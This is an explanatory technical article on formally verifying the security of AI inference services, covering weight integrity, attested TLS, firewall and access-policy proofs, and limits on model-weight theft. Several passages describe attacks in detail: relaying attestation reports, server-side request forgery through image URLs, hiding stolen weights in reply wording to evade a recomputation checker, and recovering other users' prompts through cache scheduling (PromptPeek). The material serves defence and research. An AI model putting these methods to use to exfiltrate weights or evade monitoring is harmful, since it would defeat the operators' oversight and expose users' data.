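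A model of 140 gigabytes has about 34 million blocks of 4 kilobytes. Tinfoil uses dm-verity, a part of Linux that builds a hash tree over these blocks. Each node holds 128 hashes, so the tree has four levels instead of the 26 it would need if each node held two. The hashes take up about 0.8 percent of the model's size, and the root hash is 32 bytes.

The weights are checked block by block as they are read from disk. Checking a signature on the whole file once would be simpler, but a malicious host could change the disk after the check and before the engine reads the data. The block-by-block check makes loading from a fast disk take about 80 percent longer, but it doesn't affect speed once the weights are in GPU memory.

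Anyone can download a public model, compute the root of its hash tree and compare it with the one in the attestation report. For a private model, customers can tell only whether the weights have changed. The tree shows only which bytes the engine read. A provider could have the engine compress the weights to a lower precision after reading them, so the report has to cover the engine and its settings too.

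### Verified cryptographic code

Every link in this chain uses hashes, signatures or encryption, and a bug in the code that implements them could undermine the whole chain. Cryptographic functions are good targets for proof because they are short and have exact mathematical specifications. Researchers wrote HACL*, a library from the project behind EverParse, in F* and compiled it to C. Its proofs cover memory safety, functional correctness and secret independence. Firefox and Python include parts of it. For AWS-LC, Amazon's cryptographic library, engineers proved selected functions correct in existing C and assembly code. An operator therefore has to check that the proofs cover the algorithm and processor in use. Even so, researchers have reported bugs in libraries described as verified.

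Secret independence matters because correct code can leak a key through its running time. Suppose a server compares a 16-byte authentication tag with the expected one and stops at the first wrong byte. An attacker who can measure the delay learns how many bytes were right, and can find the whole tag in at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 attempts instead of up to 2^128. A proof of secret independence shows that any two runs with the same public inputs but different secrets take the same branches and access the same addresses. This is a form of noninterference in which the observer sees the program's path as well as its results. The proof still assumes that no instruction's running time depends on the secret.

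### Proofs about protocols

Two programs can encrypt correctly and still be insecure if they exchange the wrong messages. ProVerif and Tamarin are tools that check the design of a protocol. They model each message as a symbolic expression such as enc(k, m), which an attacker can decrypt only with the key k. The attacker controls the network and can read, drop, alter and replay messages in any number of simultaneous sessions. The tool proves that no sequence of steps breaks the stated property, returns an attack, or fails to reach an answer.

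Researchers applied both tools to TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol behind HTTPS, while its designers were still drafting it. A Tamarin analysis found that one proposal would have let an attacker impersonate a client, and the designers changed it before publishing the standard in 2018.

SPDM is a protocol that lets hardware components authenticate each other and set up encrypted sessions. NVIDIA's confidential GPUs use it for their channel to the virtual machine. SPDM has two main modes for starting a session, one based on certificates and public keys and the other on a secret key that both sides already hold. *Formal Analysis of SPDM* (Cremers, Dax and Naska, 2023) modelled the modes separately. *Breaking and Provably Restoring Authentication* (2025) put all the modes into one Tamarin model, and the tool found an attack that combines the certificate and shared-key modes.

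Without knowing the shared key, the attacker started a session in the public-key mode, whose first step requires no secret, and then sent the closing message of the shared-key mode. The device did not check that the two messages belonged to the same mode, so it accepted the attacker as a holder of the shared key. The researchers carried out the attack on SPDM's reference implementation, and the flaw was rated 9 out of 10 for severity. They then designed a repair and proved in Tamarin that the repaired protocol has no attacks of this kind. Both the reference implementation and the standard now include the repair. The attack works only on devices that accept both modes, so it doesn't show that any particular GPU was vulnerable.

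The Tamarin proof covers the protocol's messages but not the code that sends them. An implementation of the repaired protocol could still have a buffer overflow or skip a signature check that the model includes. Conversely, proving the code correct would not have prevented the original flaw if the specification had allowed the two modes to mix. A complete argument needs a proof that the protocol is secure and another that the code implements it. The libsignal proofs by Chaudhuri and colleagues are unusual because they establish properties such as authentication for the machine code.

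### Attestation inside TLS

A customer needs to know that the attestation report describes the machine at the other end of the encrypted connection. TLS alone shows only that a server holds the key for a name such as example.com, while an attestation report identifies the software but not who owns the machine. "Attested TLS" combines the two, and formal analysis has found serious flaws in several versions.

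Some versions replace the server's certificate with the attestation report. Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026) found in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* that an attacker can then divert the connection to any server that runs the same software in a protected environment. An attacker who has broken into one such machine, perhaps one that they own, could therefore divert everyone's connections to it.

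Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, studied a different attack, called a relay. They analysed designs that send the report during the TLS handshake, the opening exchange in which the two sides agree on keys. The property they wanted to prove is roughly:

```
for every report r and all session keys x and y:
    if    a client accepts r in a session with key x
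    and   a server issued r for a session with key y
    then  x = y
```

In the simplest faulty design, the only link between the attestation report and the connection is a random number from the client. The client connects to the attacker by mistake and sends its number. The attacker opens a separate connection to a genuine server, passes on the number, receives a signed report containing it, and forwards the report to the client. All the client's checks succeed, but the client encrypts its prompt with a key it shares with the attacker.

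Putting the server's public key in the attestation report prevents an attacker from relaying a genuine server's report as their own, as long as the matching private key stays secret. If the private key leaks, the attacker can use it to complete the handshake and then relay the report. Ordinary TLS would also fail if its private key leaked, but attested TLS is supposed to protect the customer from the operator, who may have supplied the key.

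Sardar and colleagues used ProVerif to test seven ways of linking the attestation report to the TLS connection and found all seven insecure. This is hard to fix because the report can't depend on the key for the customer's data. TLS derives that key from every handshake message up to the server's last one, and the server sends its report before then. A report sent after the handshake can depend on the key, and Sardar (2026), in *Formal Analysis of Attested TLS*, knew of no attacks on that approach as of April. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) presents a way to link the current session to the attested machine without changing the service.

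According to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), the affected systems include Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp, which runs AI features on users' messages. Sardar notes that Trail of Bits had reviewed Meta's system extensively, but without formal methods. By September 2026, Privasys had changed its software to perform attestation after the handshake. Sardar and colleagues, who are campaigning for that change, still considered Meta's system and Edgeless Systems' Contrast vulnerable.

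### Software that guards a confidential virtual machine

A confidential virtual machine is designed to withstand a malicious hypervisor, so it can't rely on the hypervisor for security services. On AMD processors, a small security module can provide them from inside the virtual machine, at a higher privilege level than the guest operating system. *VeriSMo* (Zhou, Anjali and colleagues, 2024) presents the first verified module of this kind, built using Rust and Verus. VeriSMo can lock the guest kernel's code against changes, and it continues the chain of measurements after the guest has started. An attestation report then has two parts, one from the hardware about VeriSMo and one from VeriSMo about the guest. A bug in the module could therefore make a compromised guest look genuine.

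A program can expose a secret to the hypervisor in two lines of code, by turning off encryption for a page of memory and then writing the secret to it. The hypervisor can also interrupt the module between any two instructions and change the hardware's state, which makes ordinary step-by-step reasoning difficult.

Zhou and colleagues split the proof in two. The upper part models a machine whose hypervisor may act at any moment. It shows that the virtual machine's memory stays private and intact, provided that the module meets certain conditions whenever it changes a page table or accepts a page from the hypervisor. The lower part is a Verus proof that the module's code meets those conditions, even when it runs on several processor cores at once. Verus checks all the code in about six minutes on a 32-core machine. While writing the proof, the researchers found a subtle condition for confidentiality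 that AMD's security module did not account for.

VeriSMo's proof assumes that the processor and a previously verified cryptographic library work correctly. It doesn't cover physical attacks, and the hypervisor can still prevent the virtual machine from running. VeriSMo also depends on a processor feature that limits which interrupts the hypervisor can send. Mainstream Linux did not support this feature at the time, so the researchers used a modified version of Linux.

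Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture gives firmware a larger role in protecting virtual machines, called Realms. Hardware keeps a table of which memory belongs to Realms and checks every access against it, including direct access by devices. The hypervisor still decides how much memory each Realm gets, but it must go through the firmware to change the allocation. Li, Li and colleagues verified the C and assembly code of an early prototype of this firmware in *Design and Verification of the Arm Confidential Compute Architecture* (2022).

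Strict noninterference does not hold for this system, because the hypervisor may take memory away from a Realm at any time and the Realm will detect the loss. Li and colleagues instead described an ideal machine in which every Realm has physically separate memory and registers, and information moves only through listed channels. They proved that the real firmware gives the same confidentiality and integrity as this ideal machine. The proof has 43 layers, but a reader needs to trust only the approximately 200 lines of specification that describe the ideal machine. The proof does not cover side channels, physical attacks or denial of service.

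The hardware did not exist in 2022, so the researchers ran the prototype on a simulator and on existing Arm chips. The firmware in later products isn't necessarily the code they verified. According to slides from Arm, a second model checker later reported 23 new violations in the architecture's components. Neither VeriSMo's proof nor the Arm one covers the GPU's firmware, so customers who use a confidential GPU have to trust its manufacturer for that part.

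### Connecting the report to a proof

Without a proof, attestation shows only that known software is running. A server with a version of vLLM older than 0.27.0 can produce a valid report, even though one of its GPU kernels may give one user another user's results. The report also describes the software only as it was at startup. If a malicious image in a request later takes over the engine, the boot measurement stays the same. A proof that no request can make the engine run an attacker's code would rule this out, so the measurement would remain a good description of the running program.

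A proof without attestation is of little use to a remote customer, because even if the theorem is true of the published engine, the customer has no evidence that the provider runs it. To rely on both the proof and the attestation, the customer has to know that the theorem and the attested measurement refer to the same program.

Matching the attested file to the proof is simplest when the theorem is about compiled code, as with xv6, because the hardware can hash the same bytes that the proof describes. Most proofs are about source code, so someone also has to show that the measured file was built from that source. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the source gets an identical file and can compare its hash with the published one. Every party can then detect extra code inserted by a build server, but not a compiler fault that puts the same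 error in everyone's copy.

Each update changes the measurement. The provider has to repair the proof and publish the new hash, and the key server has to approve the new version and withdraw the old one. This would be a heavy burden for an engine that changes every week, which is another reason to give the keys to a small loader that rarely changes.

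## Access rules, network rules and limits on outgoing data

A key server that checks attestation reports also needs rules about who may request which key. Storage systems and firewalls depend on similar rules, and even correct software will enforce a wrong rule. Rules are easier to analyse than programs because most rule languages have no loops. A tool can translate a whole rule set into one logical formula, and an SMT solver can then search all possible requests or packets for one that breaks a requirement.

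### An access policy as a formula

Cedar, Amazon's policy language, allows a request only if at least one "permit" policy matches it and no "forbid" policy does. Suppose a company keeps its model weights in a store that only the loader, the small program that decrypts them, should be able to read. In simplified notation, its policies are:

```
permit   if  principal in Engineers      and  action = read
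permit   if  principal = loader          and  action = read
forbid   if  resource.label = "weights"  and  principal != loader
```

The principal is whoever makes the request. To check the policies, an engineer asks the solver for a request that should be impossible:

```
find a request q such that
    (some permit matches q)  and  not (some forbid matches q)
    and  q.resource in WeightStore  and  q.principal != loader
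```

The solver finds a solution in which an engineer reads a copy of the weights labelled "backup". The company can fix this by making the forbid policy cover everything in the store, whatever its label. The formula then requires the principal to both be and not be the loader, so the solver reports that no solution exists. This result holds for every user, file and label, including any added later.

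The same method can compare two versions of a policy. Before changing a rule, an engineer can use it to look for a request that the new version allows and the old one refuses.

The result depends on a correct translation from policies to formulas. Amazon's engineers moved their formal model of Cedar from Dafny to Lean and proved in Lean that the solver's formula has a solution exactly when a matching request exists. They left loops and general regular expressions out of Cedar partly to make this exact translation possible. AWS uses a similar analyser, Zelkova, on its older access policies to warn customers whose storage is open to the public. Neither tool can detect that the wrong person is in the Engineers group, or that a program never checks the policy, as on the vLLM routes that skip the API key.

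### Firewalls and the order of their rules

Cedar's policies have no order, but a firewall usually applies the first matching rule that accepts or drops a packet. *Verified Firewall Ruleset Verification with Isabelle/HOL* (Diekmann, 2015) gives an example in which one rule drops traffic to port 22, used for remote login, and a later rule accepts everything from addresses beginning with 192.168. A computer on the local network therefore can't open a new remote login, even though the later rule alone would allow it. Logins already in progress continue because an earlier rule accepts packets from established connections.

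In the formula for a firewall, each rule's condition includes the negation of the conditions before it. In *Verified iptables Firewall Analysis and Verification*, Diekmann, Hupel and colleagues (2018) gave iptables, Linux's older firewall, a formal meaning in Isabelle and proved that their steps for simplifying rule lists are correct. iptables has many kinds of condition and keeps gaining more, so their tool may not recognise them all. It can treat an unrecognised condition as true in an accept rule and false in a drop rule. The simplified firewall then accepts every packet that the real one accepts, and possibly others. If the simplified firewall blocks all forbidden packets, so does the real one, but the analysis may raise false alarms.

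Such a query can reveal a serious weakness in an inference server. Some engines let a client supply the web address of an image, which the engine downloads. An attacker can supply the address of an internal service instead, and the engine will fetch it from inside the network. This attack is known as server-side request forgery. Suppose the company's internal addresses all begin with 10, and these rules govern the engine's new outgoing connections:

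```
1   accept   if  port = 443                    (HTTPS)
2   drop     if  destination in 10.0.0.0/8     (internal)
3   accept   if  port = 80                     (HTTP)
4   drop     everything else
```

The rules accept a connection to destination d and port p under this condition, and the engineer asks whether it can hold for an internal address:

```
accept(d, p)  =   p = 443
                  or  (p = 80  and  d not in 10.0.0.0/8)

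find d, p such that   accept(d, p)  and  d in 10.0.0.0/8
```

The solver returns an answer such as d = 10.0.3.7 and p = 443, which might be the key server. Rule 1 accepts the connection before rule 2 can drop it. After the engineer swaps these two rules, the condition becomes:

```
accept(d, p)  =   d not in 10.0.0.0/8  and  (p = 443  or  p = 80)
```

The query now has no solution among all 2^48 (about 281 trillion) combinations of address and port. But the server may still be vulnerable, because the query's definition of "internal" is too narrow. On many cloud platforms, a machine can fetch its own temporary credentials from 169.254.169.254, which the definition excludes because it doesn't begin with 10. If the engineer adds the range 169.254.0.0/16 to the definition, the solver finds this address on port 80, and the company needs another drop rule.

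A firewall rule is more reliable than checking the URL inside the engine because it applies to the IP address the engine actually connects to. An attacker can get past a URL check by registering a harmless-looking domain name that points to an internal address, or by using a public page that redirects to one. The proof about the firewall rule covers both attacks.

The solver's example identifies a bad packet, but it may be hard to tell which rule in a long list to change. Al Farooq, Akash and Sarker (2026) use firewall logs to trace decisions to the rules that caused them, but this helps only with traffic that has already occurred. Chiplunkar, Pit-Claudel and Chlipala avoid hand-written rule lists in *Automated Synthesis of Verified Firewalls*. An administrator describes the desired behaviour, and the researchers' compiler, designed in the proof assistant Coq (now called Rocq), turns the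 description into a packet filter.

### Paths through a network

AWS's reachability analysers apply this reasoning to a customer's whole virtual network. They combine the routing tables, firewalls and gateways into one logical model and search it for a path between two points, without sending any packets. If a path exists, they show the engineer each hop.

The model describes how the network forwards packets, not what programs do with them. For example, a firewall might block the engine from reaching the key server but let it contact a web proxy that can reach that server. The proxy can then fetch a page from the key server for the engine, even though no packet travels directly between the engine and the key server. An engineer who wants to rule out server-side request forgery has to treat every such proxy as part of the path.

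### Proving that an optimiser preserves the rules

nftables, the successor to iptables, groups rules into chains and attaches some of the chains to points in the Linux kernel where packets pass. Its command-line tool can also merge rules so that the kernel checks them faster. This example comes from a change log published by Netfilter, the project that develops nftables:

```
before:   accept  if  source = 1.1.1.1  and  destination = 2.2.2.2
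          drop    if  source = 1.1.1.2  and  destination = 3.3.3.3

after:    look up (destination, source) in this map:
              (2.2.2.2, 1.1.1.1) : accept
              (3.3.3.3, 1.1.1.2) : drop
```

The optimiser is correct if every packet gets the same verdict before and after the change. An engineer can check one rule set by using a solver to search for a packet whose two verdicts differ. A correctness proof for the optimiser itself covers every rule set, but it has to deal with awkward cases. A patch titled *optimize* describes two rules with the same condition, where the first sends packets through another chain that can return them to the second. Both rules can therefore apply to one packet, but a map holds only one verdict per key. The tool merged the rules into a map, which caused an error.

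Other mistakes could change what a firewall does without any error message. Neira Ayuso's *optimize* (2025) corrects a reversed comparison, which treated two different ways of rejecting a packet as the same. Sutter's *optimize* (2025) corrects one that read the wrong bytes in memory. If the optimiser wrongly treats two rules as alike, some packets may get the wrong verdict.

In 2026, a team at Basis applied formal proof to nftables and found two bugs that the team says direct searches had missed. Bug searches are also improving. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compared four ways of using language models to find logic bugs, which seldom cause the crashes that automated tools look for, and the simplest worked best. Searching may therefore take less effort than formal proof to find such bugs, though it can't replace a proof.

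The Basis proofs left out what happens in the kernel while it replaces one rule set with another. In *Vmap lookup transiently fails during atomic ruleset reload under load*, a user reports that packets briefly skipped a map rule during a reload and reached later rules, even when the new rules were identical to the old ones. Any analysis of the rule text alone would miss such a failure because the text was correct throughout.

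### How long it takes to steal a model

Firewall rules control where data can go, and a rate limit controls how much can leave in a given time. A model with 500 billion weights at two bytes each takes up one terabyte. If the limit is one gigabyte a day, an attacker who controls the engine needs 1,000 days to send out all the weights, and by then the owner may have noticed or the model may be obsolete.

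The figure depends on several conditions. Each row below changes one of them:

| Condition | Time to steal the model |
|---|---|
| One gateway, 1 GB a day | 1,000 days |
| The attacker compresses the weights to four bits each | 250 days |
| Ten gateways, each with its own 1 GB limit | 100 days |
| The gateway restarts every hour and forgets its count | 42 days |
| 10,000 servers, each with its own 1 GB limit | 2.4 hours |
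| The attacker already has an encrypted copy and needs only the key | Less than a second |

The last row is based on a warning about backups in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), by Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues. An attacker who copies encrypted weights from a backup service then only needs to get a small key out of the main servers. No practical rate limit would stop a 32-byte key, so encrypted copies need protection as well.

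The 1,000-day figure holds only if all outgoing traffic passes through the gateway, which the operator has to prove. An engineer can check this with a reachability analyser by deleting the gateway from the network model and searching for any remaining path from the engine to the outside. The network model has to include the management network, the logging and backup systems, and the service that looks up domain names, since each can carry data out.

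The gateway's counter needs a proof too. Its main function might look like this:

```
send(packet):
    invariant   bytes sent today  <=  used  <=  LIMIT

    if packet.length > LIMIT - used:
        drop packet
    else:
        used = used + packet.length
        save used to disk
        transmit packet
```

The order of the last three lines matters. If the power fails after the gateway saves the count but before it transmits the packet, it has counted a packet it never sent, which is harmless. If it transmitted first, an attacker who could crash it before it saved could send uncounted packets. Saving the count for every packet would be slow, so a real gateway might reserve a megabyte at a time and count the whole megabyte as used after a crash.

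On a machine with several processor cores, the proof also has to treat the comparison and the addition as one indivisible step, because otherwise two packets could each pass the test when there is room for only one. Since the limit is daily, the trusted computing base must include the clock. Anyone who can move the clock forward gets a new day's allowance. The engine must also have no permission to change the limit or reload the rules.

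Firewall counters are not always reliable. In *Nft reset for set counters gives wrong results*, a user reports that resetting some nftables counters left them at about 2^32 instead of zero. A gateway with a daily limit of 1 GB would block all traffic if its counter started the day at that value, while a counter that read too low would let too much data out. *Foundational Verification of Stateful P4 Packet Processing* presents a Coq framework for proving properties of network switches that remember earlier packets. A daily byte limit needs this kind of reasoning because it applies to a whole sequence of packets.

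The gateway also depends on the operating system beneath it. Zhang (2026), in *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports*, describes a Microsoft lab's search for kernel flaws, which led to 33 CVE numbers and eight working exploits that give a local user full control of a machine. Krčmář, in *Chyba v nf_tables způsobená jedním vykřičníkem umožňuje získat roota*, reports another such flaw in the kernel part of nftables, caused by a single exclamation mark. An attacker must already be able to run code on the machine to use these flaws. The gateway should therefore run on separate hardware, or at least in a separate virtual machine, so that an attacker who has taken over the engine can only send it packets.

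### Ordinary replies as a way out

Anthropic already limits outgoing traffic, according to Rinberg and colleagues, but a limit of 1 GB a day would be too low for a popular service. The service's gateway has to let replies to users through, and a compromised engine can hide data in their wording. An attacker posing as a customer can then collect the replies and decode the data. If the service sends out a terabyte a day and the attacker could use all of it, they could steal a one-terabyte model in a day.

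Rinberg and colleagues' defence recomputes a random sample of replies on a separate, trusted server. An API server logs each prompt, the reply and the random seed that the sampler should have used. The trusted server then processes the prompt and reply together in one prefill pass, which gives the model's scores at every position. This is several times faster than generating the reply again.

An honest reply can differ from the recomputation because of rounding. vLLM's sampler adds noise derived from the seed to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. The checker regenerates the same noise and estimates how likely it is that rounding differences would have led an honest engine to choose the token in the reply. The further that token's total falls below the highest, the more suspicious it is.

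### The security game

To define how much data can escape, Rinberg and colleagues describe a game between the attacker and the checker:

1. The attacker prepares a sender and a receiver, which can agree on any code in advance.
2. The game draws a random seed and a random string X of n bits, which stands for the weights.
3. The sender sees X and the seed, and writes a reply.
4. If the checker flags the reply, the attacker loses.
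5. The receiver sees the reply and the seed, and wins by recovering X exactly.

Suppose the checker would accept N different replies for a given prompt and seed. The receiver can then produce at most N different guesses, so the chance that one of them matches X is at most N / 2^n. A reply therefore carries at most log2(N) bits, whatever encoding the sender uses.

Without a checker, a 500-token reply could carry about 8,000 bits if the vocabulary allows about 16 bits per token. In Rinberg and colleagues' experiments, rounding leaves the next token undetermined at about 2 percent of positions, or 10 positions in a reply of this length. If the checker accepts two tokens at each of those positions and one everywhere else, it accepts 2^10 possible replies, so the reply can carry at most 10 bits. A capable attacker might find prompts with more such positions, a possibility they leave for future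 work.

Their general theorem also bounds the rate of false alarms, but this bound exceeds 100 percent at any threshold strict enough to restrict the attacker, so the rate has to be measured. They also give two bounds for a receiver who doesn't know the seed. When 2 percent of positions have two choices, one bound allows little more than 0.02 bits per token. The other, which they describe as stronger, allows 0.86 bits as printed, so its formula probably contains a mistake.

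### Results and assumptions

The researchers tested two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion weights, and two Qwen mixture-of-experts models, the larger with 30 billion. They ran 500 prompts from real conversations through vLLM, with replies of up to 500 tokens. The checker gave about 0.1 percent of honest tokens in the largest model the worst possible score. To reduce false alarms, they added a second test based on how highly the model ranks a token before the sampler adds noise. If a badly scored token is still among the model's top eight, the checker classifies it as suspicious but not dangerous, and counts it as carrying at most three bits.

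On the 30-billion-weight model, the method reduced the data an attacker could send to less than 0.5 percent of the original amount. Stealing a one-terabyte model from a service that sends out a terabyte a day would then take more than 200 days instead of one. The method became slightly less effective with prompts of up to 12,000 tokens.

The paper gives two false-positive rates for this result, below 10^-2 (1 percent) in the abstract and 10^-2 percent (0.01 percent) in the list of contributions. If 1 percent of tokens were falsely flagged, an honest 500-token reply would contain five false alarms on average. At 0.01 percent, only about one such reply in 20 would contain a false alarm. At either rate, an operator would have to combine evidence from many tokens before acting.

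Checking a small sample of replies can still catch a careless attacker. To send a terabyte at 16 bits per token, an attacker needs a billion 500-token replies, so a provider that checks one reply in 10,000 would examine about 100,000 of them. Sampling works only if the attacker can't predict which replies the provider will check. Checking a reply after it has left can't recover the data, but it gives the operator a chance to stop the theft early.

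The scheme also assumes that the trusted server is honest and doesn't leak the weights itself, that nobody can alter the logs, and that every outgoing reply answers a logged request. It doesn't cover a model that reveals its own weights as intended behaviour, since the recomputation would match. The paper's main threat model lets outside attackers choose the seed, but an appendix requires that they can't influence it. Operators should follow the appendix, because an attacker who can choose the seed can use that choice to send data out while every token passes the check.

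### What determinism would add

The remaining 0.5 percent comes from variation that the checker has to tolerate, and the amount of variation depends on how the provider runs the model. Rinberg and colleagues requested 1,000 replies from OpenAI's GPT-4o mini with the same prompt and seed, and arranged them in a tree that branches wherever two replies differ. About 5 percent of the points in the tree had more than one continuation, compared with 0.2 percent for Llama 3.1 8B on their own vLLM server.

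An engine proven to be bitwise deterministic, such as Vosti, would reduce this to zero. The checker could accept exactly one token at each position and treat any difference as evidence of an attack or a fault. In the game, N would be 1, so the attacker's choice of words would carry log2(1) = 0 bits of data. The check could still use a single prefill pass, because Vosti's prefill and decode give identical results.

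The proof applies only to the original engine, not to one an attacker installs in its place. The comparison with a trusted copy prevents the theft, and that copy must use the same configuration, including the GPU kernels and GPU type. This requirement conflicts with another way to secure the checker, which is to run it on different hardware with simpler software so that one flaw can't compromise both servers.

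The checker also has to confirm that each reply ends where it should. Vosti's definition of determinism allows a reply to stop early, and an attacker could send about nine bits by choosing where to cut off a 500-token reply. Packet timing and size could also carry data, even if every word were correct.

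## Attacks that the formal models leave out

A proof rules out an attack only if its model includes whatever the attack uses. Models of serving stacks usually omit running times, message sizes, physical faults and much of the surrounding software. Some omissions are unavoidable because nobody can write the missing specification. Others occur because manufacturers don't publish how their hardware behaves, or because a proof or a safer design would take too many resources.

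### Reading other users' prompts through a shared cache

With prefix sharing, a request runs faster if someone else has recently sent the same opening tokens. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024) describes how response times reveal such a match. *I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents PromptPeek, an attack that works without measuring response times. It relies on SGLang's default scheduling at the time, which served the waiting request with the longest cached prefix first.

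Suppose a victim has sent "Imagine you are an IT expert", and the attacker has already recovered "Imagine you are". The attacker uses their own language model to generate likely next words and sends a request for each one, surrounded by filler requests that keep the queue full. The guess ending in "an" matches one more cached token than the other guesses, so its reply arrives before theirs. The attacker repeats this for each token.

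Researchers tried to recover 1,333 prompts from a Llama model with 13 billion parameters, without knowing anything about the prompts. They recovered 1,075 completely and 236 partly. An attacker who knows the template of an application's prompts only has to guess the user's details. In one fitness prompt, 60 guesses revealed the user's gender, age, weight and height.

The figure of 60 does not include filler requests. The test server ran up to 16 requests at once, so the attack needs at least 17 fillers before each batch of guesses and 17 after it. The researchers sent their guesses one at a time in this test, so 60 guesses would require at least 2,040 fillers. At 40 requests every three hours, the rate they assumed for ordinary users, a single account would need more than six days. Larger batches of guesses need fewer fillers in total, but a strict rate limit would still make the attack much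 harder.

The experiments also ran on one local GPU, but a public cloud may send the attacker's and victim's requests to different machines. ByteDance acknowledged the side channel, and Wu and colleagues were discussing changes with SGLang's developers when they published.

Vosti's determinism theorem does not rule out PromptPeek, because a request's view contains only that request's own outputs, while PromptPeek compares the order of several replies. Engineers could close this gap without modelling time by treating the order of a tenant's replies as one of the tenant's outputs. Noninterference would then fail for any scheduler that prioritizes prefixes cached for other tenants.

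Separate caches stop tenants from reusing one another's entries. The invariant is short:

```
for every cache block b that request r reuses:
    tenant(b) = tenant(r)
```

This is a property of a single run, so a proof like Vosti's could include it alongside the check that the tokens match. The property would also have excluded the vLLM bug that dropped the cache salt. It does not fully hide other tenants' activity, because a busy tenant can still force the engine to evict another tenant's blocks and so change the order of that tenant's replies. Preventing this would require at least a fixed share of memory for each tenant.

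Separate caches for each tenant use more memory. Wu and colleagues put the KV cache at roughly one megabyte per token. If 40 tenants use the same 1,000 tokens of instructions, one shared copy takes 1 gigabyte and separate copies take 40 gigabytes, which is half the memory of the GPU in the experiments. Newer models store less per token, but this helps the attacker because prompts stay in the cache longer. On a Llama model with a more compact cache, PromptPeek completely recovered all 153 prompts in one dataset.

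Wu and colleagues suggest a defence with less overhead, in which the scheduler gives priority to a request only if it matches several more tokens than the others. An attacker then has to guess several tokens at once. If one token takes about 10 guesses, three together take about 1,000. vLLM's rule of reusing only full blocks of 16 tokens has a similar effect. Neither defence rules out the attack, since an attacker who knows everything in a block except a four-digit code needs at most 10,000 guesses.

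### Inferring a topic from encrypted traffic

TLS hides the content of a message but not its length, because the encrypted version is longer by a constant amount. Many services stream replies one token at a time, so an eavesdropper on the network can see roughly how long each token is and when it was sent.

In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether the sizes and timing of encrypted replies reveal what a conversation is about. They had a language model write 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering, and sent each version 100 times to each of 28 models, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers to pick out the money-laundering conversations from the sizes and timing of the replies, then tested the classifiers on versions of the question held back from training.

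A classifier that separated the two groups perfectly would score 100 percent. In the paper's table, the best classifier scored at least 98 percent for 13 models, although the text gives the number above 98 percent as 17. The lowest score was 71 percent, for an Amazon model.

McDonald and Bar Or also estimated how well the attack would work if only one conversation in 10,000 concerned the target topic. For 17 models, they project that an eavesdropper could find 5 to 20 percent of those conversations with no false alarms. This projection is fragile because 100 percent precision means only that a fairly small test had no false alarms. None of the projected precision figures falls between 10.5 and 100 percent, and a single false alarm among about 2,340 unrelated questions would be enough to produce the 10.5 percent figure. However, the classifiers kept improving with more training data, and a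 government or internet provider could collect far more.

The researchers measured three defences on GPT-4o mini, which was unusually hard to protect:

| Defence | Score before | Score after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding added to each token | 97.5% | 92.9% | Some extra traffic |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | Less smooth streaming |
| Injecting fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

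Sending tokens in groups worked much better for most of the other models tested. OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft deployed fixes between August and October 2025, after the researchers had collected their data. Other providers declined to make changes, and several had not replied by November.

All three defences leave traffic that still depends on the text, so noninterference does not hold for any of them. It can hold for a sender with a fixed rate and a fixed packet size:

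```
every 50 milliseconds while the connection is open:
    take up to 40 bytes of finished text from the queue
    add padding until the packet holds 40 bytes
    encrypt the packet and send it
```

Any two replies that keep the connection open for the same time now produce the same sequence of packets, but the duration still leaks some information. If the server always holds the connection open for a multiple of 30 seconds, up to five minutes, there are ten possible durations, so an observer learns at most log2(10), or about 3.3 bits. The overhead is high for short replies. A 500-token reply has about 2,250 bytes of text, but the server would send 24,000 bytes in 30 seconds.

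McDonald and Bar Or describe a compromise called NetShaper, which adjusts packet sizes and timing at regular intervals. It guarantees differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a change in the private data can alter the probability of what an observer sees. Operators can choose a weaker guarantee to reduce overhead.

Proving that every packet has 40 bytes is easy, and existing models of programs leave out packet sizes mainly because nobody has added them. Proving that the server sends a packet every 50 milliseconds is harder because it requires a model of the processor's timing. If a busy server sends packets late, the delays may reveal what it is doing.

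### What a proof about time requires

The secret-independence proofs for cryptographic code rely on what *Granite* (2026) calls the constant-time policy, under which code must keep secrets out of branches, memory addresses and the inputs to instructions whose speed varies. But compilation can reintroduce timing differences, as *DALC-CT* (2026) notes, so the proof should cover the compiled code.

An inference engine cannot meet this policy if prompts count as secret. The number of decode steps depends on the reply, so an observer who sees the engine's branches learns the reply's length.

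The policy's assumptions about the hardware can also be wrong. To save time, processors predict which way a branch will go and start executing instructions before the branch condition has been computed. If the prediction was wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in its caches. The Spectre and Meltdown attacks showed that other programs could use such traces to extract secrets, even from code that follows the constant-time rules. *Granite* presents a method for proving that a processor's design leaks only what a stated contract permits. Applying it to a commercial server requires the processor's design, which customers don't have.

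An operating system can prevent some timing leaks between programs. *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4* (Sison, 2026) gives the example of two programs that share a cache. If one finds that an access has become slow, it learns that the other has used the corresponding part of memory, although neither can read the other's data. *Time Protection* (2018) proposed that operating systems should prevent such leaks, just as they already protect memory, and described a version of seL4 that does so. This version gives programs separate copies of the kernel, divides the shared cache between them, and clears other hardware state when switching between them.

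seL4's original proofs could not cover this, because they have no concept of time, as *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) explains. It argues that a proof is possible for hardware that honours a suitable contract. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) then formalised time protection, building on seL4's existing information-flow proofs.

Engineers still have to connect the result to the kernel's C code, which according to Liang (2025) requires showing that the addresses the code touches stay within the right partition. Liang demonstrated a method on a small part of the kernel. According to the programme of the seL4 Summit (2026), the verification was still ongoing in September 2026, but a new approach had removed the main cause of breakages in seL4's existing proofs.

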